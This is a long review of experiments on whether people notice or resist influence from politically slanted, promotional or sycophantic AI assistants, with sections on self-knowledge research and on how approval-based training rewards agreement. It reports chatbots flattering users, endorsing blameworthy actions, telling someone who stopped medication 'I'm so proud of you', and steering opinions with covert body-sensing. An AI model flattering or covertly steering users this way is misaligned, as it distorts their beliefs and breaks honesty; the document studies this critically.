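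The other task was to divide a city's spare funds among public safety, education, welfare and services for veterans. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. So the chatbots moved people against their party's usual preferences after an average of only about five messages.

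Even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties towards the two policies that liberals usually support, and the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that. Comparing a slanted assistant with a neutral one therefore measures the difference between their effects, but doesn't show what people would have thought without either.

When asked at the end whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of those who had used a slanted one said that it likely or definitely was. Fisher and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but by their counts, 17 of the 111 people who had used the neutral chatbot (15%) also called it biased. These figures give a d′ of about 1.1, which means people could tell the slanted chatbots from the neutral one fairly well, although nearly half of those with a slanted chatbot missed the slant.

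### Did noticing, or knowing about AI, protect people?

Fisher and colleagues conclude that participants who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who did not, and that knowledge of AI slightly protected people. Their analysis is poorly suited to testing either claim.

The researchers scored a move towards conservative positions as positive and a move towards liberal ones as negative. They then estimated the effect of each slanted chatbot and added a single term for whether the participant had judged the chatbot correctly. If noticing the slant protected people, those who noticed it in the liberal chatbot would move less to the left, and those who noticed it in the conservative chatbot would move less to the right. These two effects have opposite signs, so they would largely cancel in a single term. The term was close to zero, but it could have been so whether or not noticing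 helped. A proper test would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each chatbot.

The study provides no good evidence that knowing about AI protected anyone. Democrats who rated themselves as knowing more about AI than most people moved further against the conservative policies than other Democrats did. But this result has the same weakness, because it is an average over all three chatbots, including the neutral one. The estimated influence of the slanted chatbots hardly changed when the researchers took AI knowledge into account. The three other tests of knowledge and opinion found nothing significant by the usual 5% standard, and neither did any of the eight tests on the budget. Fisher and colleagues say that this part of their study can suggest hypotheses but not settle them.

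It is also hard to tell whether noticing helps, because the people who notice are not a random selection. Someone may have called the chatbot biased because they had argued with it and rejected its advice. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested and the labels in the book experiment are better evidence on whether awareness protects people. Neither made a statistically clear difference to how far people moved. But the labelled group's answers showed that a warning does not guarantee awareness.

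### Four ways of asking whether people noticed

The four studies produced very different rates of noticing, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What counted as noticing | Users of a slanted assistant | Users of a neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Disagreeing that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" | 10% if it shared their view, 30% if it opposed it | Not tested |
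| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Not agreeing with a similar statement | About 25% | Not tested |
| Salvi and colleagues | Reporting any bias or promotional steering | 22% (persuasive chatbot) | 11% |
| Fisher and colleagues | Answering that the chatbot was likely or definitely biased | 54% | 15% |

The survey statement combines two qualities, "reasonable and balanced", so participants could agree with it even if they noticed the slant. For example, the suggestion about cruel and unusual punishment is reasonable, in that serious people make that argument, but it is not balanced. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The two autocomplete studies therefore probably understate how many users noticed that the suggestions leaned one way.

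Those studies also lacked a neutral assistant, which makes complaints about slant hard to interpret. Jakesch and colleagues found three times as many complaints of imbalance among people who disagreed with the assistant. Disagreement may have made these people look harder and detect a real slant, or people may call an assistant unbalanced whenever it contradicts them. In the second case, a fair assistant would have drawn many of the same complaints. Giving a fair assistant to people on both sides would help separate these explanations.

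Fisher and colleagues' direct question has the opposite drawback. Asking people whether a chatbot was biased may put the idea into their heads, and they had no "don't know" option. The false-alarm rate of 15% suggests that the question did not make people suspicious of everything. Some may still have answered "yes" for the wrong reason, because the researchers did not ask which way the chatbot leaned. Of the four studies, only the book experiment required people to point to what they had noticed, which let the researchers tell that suspicions about the neutral chatbot were mostly guesses.

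People may have noticed political slant more often than sales talk because they knew more about the subject. Wording alone probably does not explain the difference, since the false-alarm rates in the two studies were similar, so Fisher's participants were not simply readier to say "yes". They all identified with a party and would have known roughly what each side says about police or welfare, while book buyers had no comparable idea of how a fair chatbot would describe a novel. If this knowledge is the reason, people will be worst at noticing slant on the subjects they know least about, which are often the ones they ask an assistant to explain.

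### Strong slants, weak opinions and short sessions

The researchers deliberately made these slants strong. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to explore how much a language model could influence people, and Fisher and colleagues chose the word "radical" for their instructions partly because it had a strong effect. Their results show what an assistant could do if somebody set it up this way. They don't measure how slanted ordinary assistants are or how much those assistants influence their users.

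A weaker slant should influence users less but also be harder to detect. Suppose a fair assistant supports each side of a question half the time, and a slanted one supports its favoured side 86% of the time. A user who starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either, and who counts perfectly, would need about ten suggestions on average to become 95% sure that hers is slanted, if it is. If the slanted assistant favoured its side only 60% of the time, she would need nearly 150. Participants in the 2023 experiment wrote about five sentences. Real users could collect 150 examples over a few months, but hardly anyone counts, and the count would be harder to interpret if the assistant also adapted to what the user had written.

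Most of the experiments also used questions on which people's views are easy to change. Epstein (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect*, asked participants about candidates for prime minister of Australia to ensure that they were undecided. A single question and answer on a simulated voice assistant could shift their voting preferences by more than 40%. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) used ranked-choice voting, another subject on which many people have no firm view. Slanted search results strongly affected attitudes towards it, more than a sycophantic tone did. Views on the death penalty are usually firmer, so the shift that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found there and on their other contested topics is more informative than a shift on an obscure law.

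All four main studies measured opinions or choices within minutes of using the assistant. Nobody knows whether the half-point shift would have lasted a week, or whether writing a second essay would have added to it. It is also unclear whether longer use would make people more likely to notice the slant. They would have more chances to spot a pattern, but the assistant would also have more chances to shape the views they use to judge it. In the 2023 experiment, people noticed the slant least when the assistant already agreed with them, and someone it gradually persuaded would end up in the same position.

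## Experiments on whether people know what changed their minds

A user can check an assistant's output for slant by rereading it and comparing it with other sources. To find out whether the assistant changed her mind, she has to remember her earlier opinion and also know what she would think now if she had never used the assistant. Researchers estimate that hypothetical opinion with a comparison group, but an individual doesn't have one.

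The experiments on this problem measure awareness (knowing that something influenced you) and resistance (being influenced less by it), which are easy to confuse.

### Forgetting what one used to think

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes two experiments in which people changed their minds without realising it. In the first, from 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views. Students who felt they had freely chosen to write moved toward the position in their essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

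In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students on 30 issues, including whether children should be bused to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the opposite case. Most supporters of busing became opponents. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Students in the comparison group remembered accurately, but the former supporters, on average, recalled having opposed busing. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

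People may have inferred their old opinion from their present one. This is reasonable, since most opinions stay the same from one week to the next, but it gives the wrong answer when an opinion has changed.

### Naming the wrong cause

People who know what they chose can still be wrong about why. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

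Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to decide who is mistaken. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. But about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so about half were probably right that the pairs hadn't influenced them.

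Nisbett and Wilson therefore took the number of students who reported an influence when asked about it directly, and divided it by the estimated number whom the word pairs had influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244% across the eight target words. For some words nobody reported a real influence, and for others far more students reported one than the estimated number influenced.

People also credit the wrong source for an idea. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier wandered past and set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that other tests had shown to be useless.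 All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

People also often reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

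Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by considering what could plausibly have caused them. These explanations will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If so, users should recognise the influence of a chatbot that openly argues with them more easily than that of an autocomplete tool that supplies half a sentence.

Nisbett and Wilson pointed out some of the weaknesses in these demonstrations. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied that position affected their choice because admitting it would have made them look silly.

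### Why looking inward reassures people

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people would notice being handed a photograph they had not chosen. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, except on three trials, when he secretly handed over the other one. On some trials, he asked participants to explain their choice.

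Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. The swaps were no easier to detect when the two faces looked less alike. Participants explained the choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the ones they had made. Some named features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman.

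Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too embarrassed to say so. The choice had no consequences, though, and people might look harder at a contract or a medical form. Even so, the experiment shows that someone can sincerely explain a choice with specific reasons that were not why they made it. A user's fluent explanation of her opinion therefore doesn't show that she reached it for the reasons she gives.

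People who find good reasons when they look inward have little cause to suspect themselves of bias. In surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) by Pronin, Lin and Ross, participants rated themselves as less prone to several common biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Any one of them could have been right, but most people can't be much less biased than people in general. Some still insisted that their self-ratings were objective after reading how the bias in question could have affected them. In the final experiment, participants thought another person's explanation of a test score was self-serving but saw no bias in their own similar explanation.

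Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes this partly to the evidence people use. They search their own thoughts for signs of bias, although bias usually leaves none there. They also assume that they perceive reality directly, so people who disagree with them seem biased. A user who accepts that chatbots sway other people might believe she is unaffected for the same reasons.

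### How good were the tests of awareness?

By 2014, many psychologists had come to believe that unconscious influences drive much of human decision-making. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed the evidence and found little of it convincing. They argued that researchers had often mistaken a poor test of awareness for a lack of awareness. A fair test should be:

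- reliable, so that a wish to look sensible or please the experimenter does not affect the answers;
- relevant, so that it asks about the information people used to decide;
- immediate, so that people have no time to forget;
- sensitive, so that people have the same cues in front of them as when they decided.

The stocking experiment fails on relevance. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. If the stockings are identical, she will choose the rightmost pair. She chose by comparing quality, so she is truthful when she gives quality as her reason. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and picks Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

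People show more self-knowledge in better-designed tests. In a 2006 experiment by David Lagnado and colleagues, participants made a long series of predictions from several clues. After each prediction, they rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings closely matched the clues' actual influence on their predictions. Clare Harries and colleagues asked doctors to make prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts showing how different doctors had weighed the patients' symptoms and test results, and picked the three most like their own practice. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

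These results undermine the claim that people have no insight into their own thinking, but they are less reassuring to someone worried about a slanted assistant. The opinion writer could correctly say that she supports closing the high street because of what happened to trade elsewhere, and still not know that an assistant had selected the examples she saw. Newell and Shanks would not call this an unconscious influence on her decision, because she is aware of the belief that led to it. But to correct a distortion, she needs to know where the belief came from.

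*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, similarly distinguishes a person's decision process from its psychological causes, and argues that failing to identify the causes does not show that people are wrong about the process. The criticisms also apply less to the busing experiment, because its participants had to recall an answer they had given on paper, and the comparison group could do it.

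### AI summaries and the reviews beneath them

Amazon shows an AI-written summary of customer reviews on many product pages. In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues compared the influence of such summaries with that of the reviews. Their 278 participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other source. The researchers varied whether each source was positive or negative. They measured a source's influence by how far the rating moved in its direction immediately after the participant saw it.

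On average, the summary moved people's feelings about a product by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It influenced them much more when it came before the reviews, where Amazon puts it. The reviews were about equally influential whether they came first or second, and they outweighed the summary when the two conflicted.

Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. They placed the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, whereas Wang and colleagues report that it was the stronger influence in 27–28%. Their more detailed figures suggest that the gap could be larger. In 27.8% of cases, the summary changed people's intention to buy more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews higher. That figure excludes any cases in which the summary was both stronger and ranked higher, which could add as much as 10.8 percentage points to the total.

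The rankings matched the stronger source about two-thirds of the time, but always ranking the reviews higher would have done about as well. People also tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, which is better evidence of some self-knowledge, though the correlations were weak (0.22 to 0.25).

Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the summaries' influence, but participants ranked helpfulness, which is not the same as influence. Suppose someone reads a glowing summary and raises her rating from three to five, then reads four glowing reviews. Her rating can't go any higher, so the summary counts as the stronger influence. She may still accurately say that the reviews helped more, because they assured her that the summary was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Asking participants directly about influence would test the conclusion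 better.

### Advice tailored to the person

Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked that question directly in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026). Their 240 participants, all with some investing experience, ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers had chosen them so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their rankings with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking. Afterwards, they ranked the companies again.

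For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, age, income and values. Separately, it adapted its way of talking to the personality of half of the participants. Every version used the same facts about the companies and the same sequence of arguments.

| | Arguments not tailored to circumstances | Arguments tailored to circumstances |
|---|---|---|
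| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average move toward the chatbot's ranking (4 is the most possible) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| How much they felt the chatbot influenced them (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Matching the chatbot's style to the user's personality had no reliable effect on any of these. Neither kind of tailoring detectably changed how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy users rated the chatbot. A company that monitored only these ratings would therefore have missed the effect on users' decisions.

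The researchers assigned the chatbot's ranking by rotating through all six possible orders, without regard to the participant. Tailoring can improve investment advice, since a person's age and income matter to how they should invest. But this chatbot could connect someone's life to whichever order it had been given, so the connection was no evidence that the order suited them. The effect was also limited, as tailoring did not detectably change how far people's stated likelihood of investing shifted toward the option the chatbot ranked first.

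Participants who received tailored arguments changed their rankings more and recognised more influence. This doesn't show that recognising influence offers no protection, because Rahman and colleagues asked about it only after the second ranking. Some participants may have noticed no influence during the conversation, and inferred that the chatbot was responsible only after seeing that their ranking had changed, when it was too late for this awareness to affect their decision.

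Less experienced investors also felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29). They moved further toward the chatbot's ranking too, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So on average, how influenced people felt roughly matched how far they had moved.

### A chatbot that could read the body

Users might find it harder to recognise influence that depends on information they never knowingly gave. In *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot, which argued against their opinions on topics such as education and social media. In two of the conversations, the software passed the measurements to the chatbot, with instructions to infer the person's state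 and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through, after one conversation of each kind.

Opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the persuasiveness of the chatbot that used it at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the one that didn't. After they learned of it, ratings fell and the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The researchers found no matching fall in how far opinions moved.

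The study's design can't establish that learning about the sensing made people think less of the chatbot but left them just as swayed by it. Disclosure always came between the second and third conversations, so tiredness or familiarity could have lowered the ratings. With only 24 people, the study could also have missed a real drop in how far opinions moved.

It is also unclear whether the body signals made the chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot received extra instructions along with the measurements, and it asked questions less often as a result. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question when sensing was on, compared with 92% when it was off. A more assertive chatbot might have been equally persuasive without any data about the user. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's measurements.

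One participant in Wei and colleagues' study said they knew the chatbot was using their signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The disclosure didn't show people which sentences the signals had affected, so they had to guess.

### Remembering whose idea it was

People can also forget over time whether an idea came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out more fully, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate about work in which AI had played a part, and least accurate when the work was mixed, for example when the chatbot had developed their own idea.

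Earlier research on human collaborators suggests a reason. In 2005 Louisa-Jayne Stark, Timothy Perfect and Stephen Newstead reported that people who had worked on improving someone else's idea were more likely to remember it later as their own. Imagining the idea did not have this effect. Improving an idea leaves memories of mental effort, which people could mistake for memories of having thought of it. Editing an assistant's suggestion takes similar effort, so although it makes writers feel in control of a text, it may also make them forget where the ideas came from.

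These experiments tested whether people remembered where an idea came from, and did not measure whether the ideas changed anyone's opinions. Forgetting the source matters most if the user later learns that the assistant was unreliable. The opinion writer might then want to reconsider everything it told her, but she would miss any claim she remembers as her own.

### Judging one's own performance

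People who work with AI can also misjudge how well they are doing. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

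Most people who overestimated their scores had still gained from using AI, so their overconfidence does not show that they should have worked alone. However, it could lead them to skip a check. The puzzle-solvers who stayed confident after following wrong advice could do the same.

People can misjudge whether AI is helping them. In early 2025, the research organisation METR studied 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgement is more likely than the slowdown to persist, because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without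 it.

### Awareness and resistance

The table separates what each study found out about awareness from what it found out about resistance.

| Study | Measure of awareness | Measure of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Goethals and Reckman | Memory of their earlier opinion | Change in opinion |
| Nisbett and Wilson (stockings) | Reasons given for the choice | Effect of position on choice |
| Johansson and colleagues | Noticing the swapped photograph | None |
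| Pronin and colleagues | Rating of their own bias | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Ranking of helpfulness, an indirect measure | Change in product ratings |
| Rahman and colleagues | Felt influence, after the decision | Change in ranking |
| Wei and colleagues | None, though participants learned of the sensing halfway through | Change in opinion |
| Zindulka and colleagues | Memory of which work involved AI | None |
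| Fernandes and colleagues | Estimate of their own score | None |

People can notice an influence and still be swayed by it. Investors who received tailored advice felt more influenced and also moved further, whereas the students in the busing experiment changed their minds without knowing it. Someone could also remain unmoved by a chatbot without noticing that it was trying to persuade her. None of these studies randomly chose some people to be made aware of an influence before they decided and compared them with people who remained unaware, so the studies can't show how much awareness helps people resist.

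Noticing an influence may help little, since people who notice it can still correct for it too little or too much, as Wilson and Brekke's review found. An opinion writer might realise that an AI assistant had made her more favourable to closing the high street, and still not know how much of that change to reverse.

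## Experiments with an assistant that agrees too readily

A sycophantic assistant takes its user's side, whereas an assistant that researchers slant deliberately takes the side they chose. If one neighbour leans toward closing the high street and another leans against it, the sycophantic assistant tells the first that closure is a good idea and the second that it is a bad one. This slant can arise from the ordinary way companies train assistants, without anyone planning it.

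### Why training on approval produces agreement

Companies train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People are shown pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores the assistant's answers, and training adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score higher. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, agreeable answers get higher scores. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites evidence that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers even when those answers are no more truthful.

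Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters choosing between two equally accurate answers pick the more agreeable one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. When two answers are equally agreeable but one contains an obvious error, they pick the correct one 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, divides the second odds by the first when the correct answer disagrees with the rater and the wrong one agrees. The correct answer then wins by odds of 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 to 1.

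If the error is hard to spot, raters might pick the correct answer only 55% of the time, or 1.22 to 1. The odds then favor the wrong but agreeable answer by 1.5 ÷ 1.22, or about 1.23 to 1, so it wins about 55% of the time. These ratings would reward accuracy only when people can check the answer, and would otherwise reward agreement. Training pushes the assistant toward whatever scores higher, so a slight preference among raters can become a regular habit in the assistant.

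Developers can use other reward signals to counteract the sycophancy that user ratings can encourage, but the balance is delicate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

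### Why agreement is hard to notice

Users have little reason to look closely at a slant toward their own view, because it contradicts nothing they believe. This may be why participants in the writing experiment by Jakesch's team complained least about an assistant that shared their view.

Examining a single answer more closely would not reveal sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths give the example of Gemini 3 Pro calling an idea for a paper on sycophantic AI "strong, timely, and high-impact". The idea may well have deserved the praise, but to judge whether the praise was informative, a user would have to know how the model responds to bad ideas.

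### How often models side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared replies from 11 models with replies from people and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, so the relative gap would be larger than 49%. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models averaged 87%, more than twice as high, according to counts in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

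Most replies took no clear position, and the researchers excluded them. With those replies included, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of cases, compared with 12% for people. Two of the smaller models endorsed users about as rarely as people did.

Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so tossing a coin would have cleared 50%. The models often disagreed with Reddit, but showing that they favoured the poster would require a comparison with posts where Reddit had cleared the poster.

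*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* includes a test that avoids this problem, in which each of 1,591 conflicts is described once from each side. Without special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of the conflicts. Sometimes neither side is at fault, so these are not all errors. The rate rose to 63% when the researchers instructed the model to please the user.

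### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply that took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

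The table shows how participants with the agreeable AI differed from those with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warm, human-like tone nor the stated source of the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it swayed them about as much, so general distrust of AI gave them little protection.

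Cheng and colleagues reported that people frequently call sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", but only 7% of participants' written comments on the agreeable AI in the preprint mentioned objectivity. That is about the same as the 8% for the disapproving AI, though more people may have thought it without writing it down. In the live conversations, neither AI was objective, because each one's verdict was set before the user typed anything.

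The live experiment provides good evidence of distortion because the AI's verdict was chosen at random and was therefore unrelated to who was right in the quarrel. But without a neutral version for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the agreeable AI made people surer of themselves or the disapproving one made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

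### Beginners with the wrong diagnosis

A technical problem has a correct answer, so researchers can tell who ended up mistaken. Bo and colleagues asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong with each program before asking the chatbot for help.

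One program had memorised its training examples too closely, a fault called overfitting. A student who mistook this for the opposite fault might ask how to fix underfitting. The sycophantic chatbot tended to support the mistaken diagnosis, while the corrective chatbot tended to correct it. Students using the corrective chatbot closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one, compared with 5% for those using the sycophantic chatbot, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

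Students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. Sycophancy did not significantly change how many statements they judged correctly, but it left their confidence less well matched to the truth. Students who used the sycophantic chatbot kept believing wrong diagnoses that the other chatbot would have led them to doubt.

In interviews, 71% of the students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. On a small sample, a human judge compared the chatbots' answers to the same mistaken questions and found the sycophantic one more validating 77% of the time. The students couldn't make this comparison because each saw only one chatbot's answer to any question.

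The corrective chatbot was better informed than most real assistants, because another model that had seen the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on to both chatbots. The 44-point gap is therefore between a chatbot that flattered students and one that corrected them with this extra help. An ordinary assistant might have missed some of the misconceptions.

### Political opinions

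*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

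Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to the assistant's one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to its validation. If they are right, an assistant that stopped complimenting users would be less pleasant to use but could distort their beliefs just as much.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, published in November 2026, seems at first to contradict these results. Its 200 participants discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and the default version had no special instructions. The researchers separately tested each version's accuracy on factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer.

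| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Participants changed their opinion | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. But this measure ignores the direction of the change, so a user who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as one who moves from "agree" to "neither". People who used the objective version strengthened their opinions less often than people who used the others. This fits what Rathje's team found, but the comparison uses raw percentages from groups of about 50 people.

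The evidence on confidence is weaker. Confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the default one, but the overall difference among the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. Average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

People liked the objective version least. They gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and trusted it less than the default version (3.73 against 4.26). These ratings don't show that people preferred falsehoods, because they never saw the accuracy tests and the topics they discussed had no correct answers. The objective version was also instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so they may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

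The two sycophantic versions, however, earned no better ratings than the default, which already strongly favored the user's view. On three sets of survey questions with two possible answers, the default matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would match it half the time.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports a longer experiment that included a neutral AI. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, often about a questionable plan, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the AI's replies.

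Users of the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also no less humble about its own knowledge than the neutral group, and no more inclined to think itself better than average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral AI.

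These results suggest that part of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the AI that pushed back. They don't settle the matter, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right oneself, and Rathje's team studied political views rather than personal problems. A reply with the compliments removed may also still accept the user's account of events.

Sycophancy did affect how people felt about the AI and other people. Users of the sycophantic version found its advice more helpful and were more inclined to act on it. All groups still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.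 In the mathematical models of delusional spirals, independent sources help correct a user's false beliefs. After three weeks, these participants still had such sources in their friends and family, but had become a little less inclined to consult them.

### What people do when they notice

Some people discount flattery when they recognise it, while others welcome it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about replies shown in 11 pairs. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative pattern. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. One reply says "I'm so proud of you", while the other suggests speaking to a healthcare provider.

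Participants readily objected to unsupported agreement, but often treated flattery as normal chatbot politeness, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most said they would resist manipulation once they recognised it. A smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

These interviews probably overstate how much people notice in daily use, because participants saw a neutral reply beside each manipulative one and the interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative. Shi and colleagues also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when the praise is for their own work.

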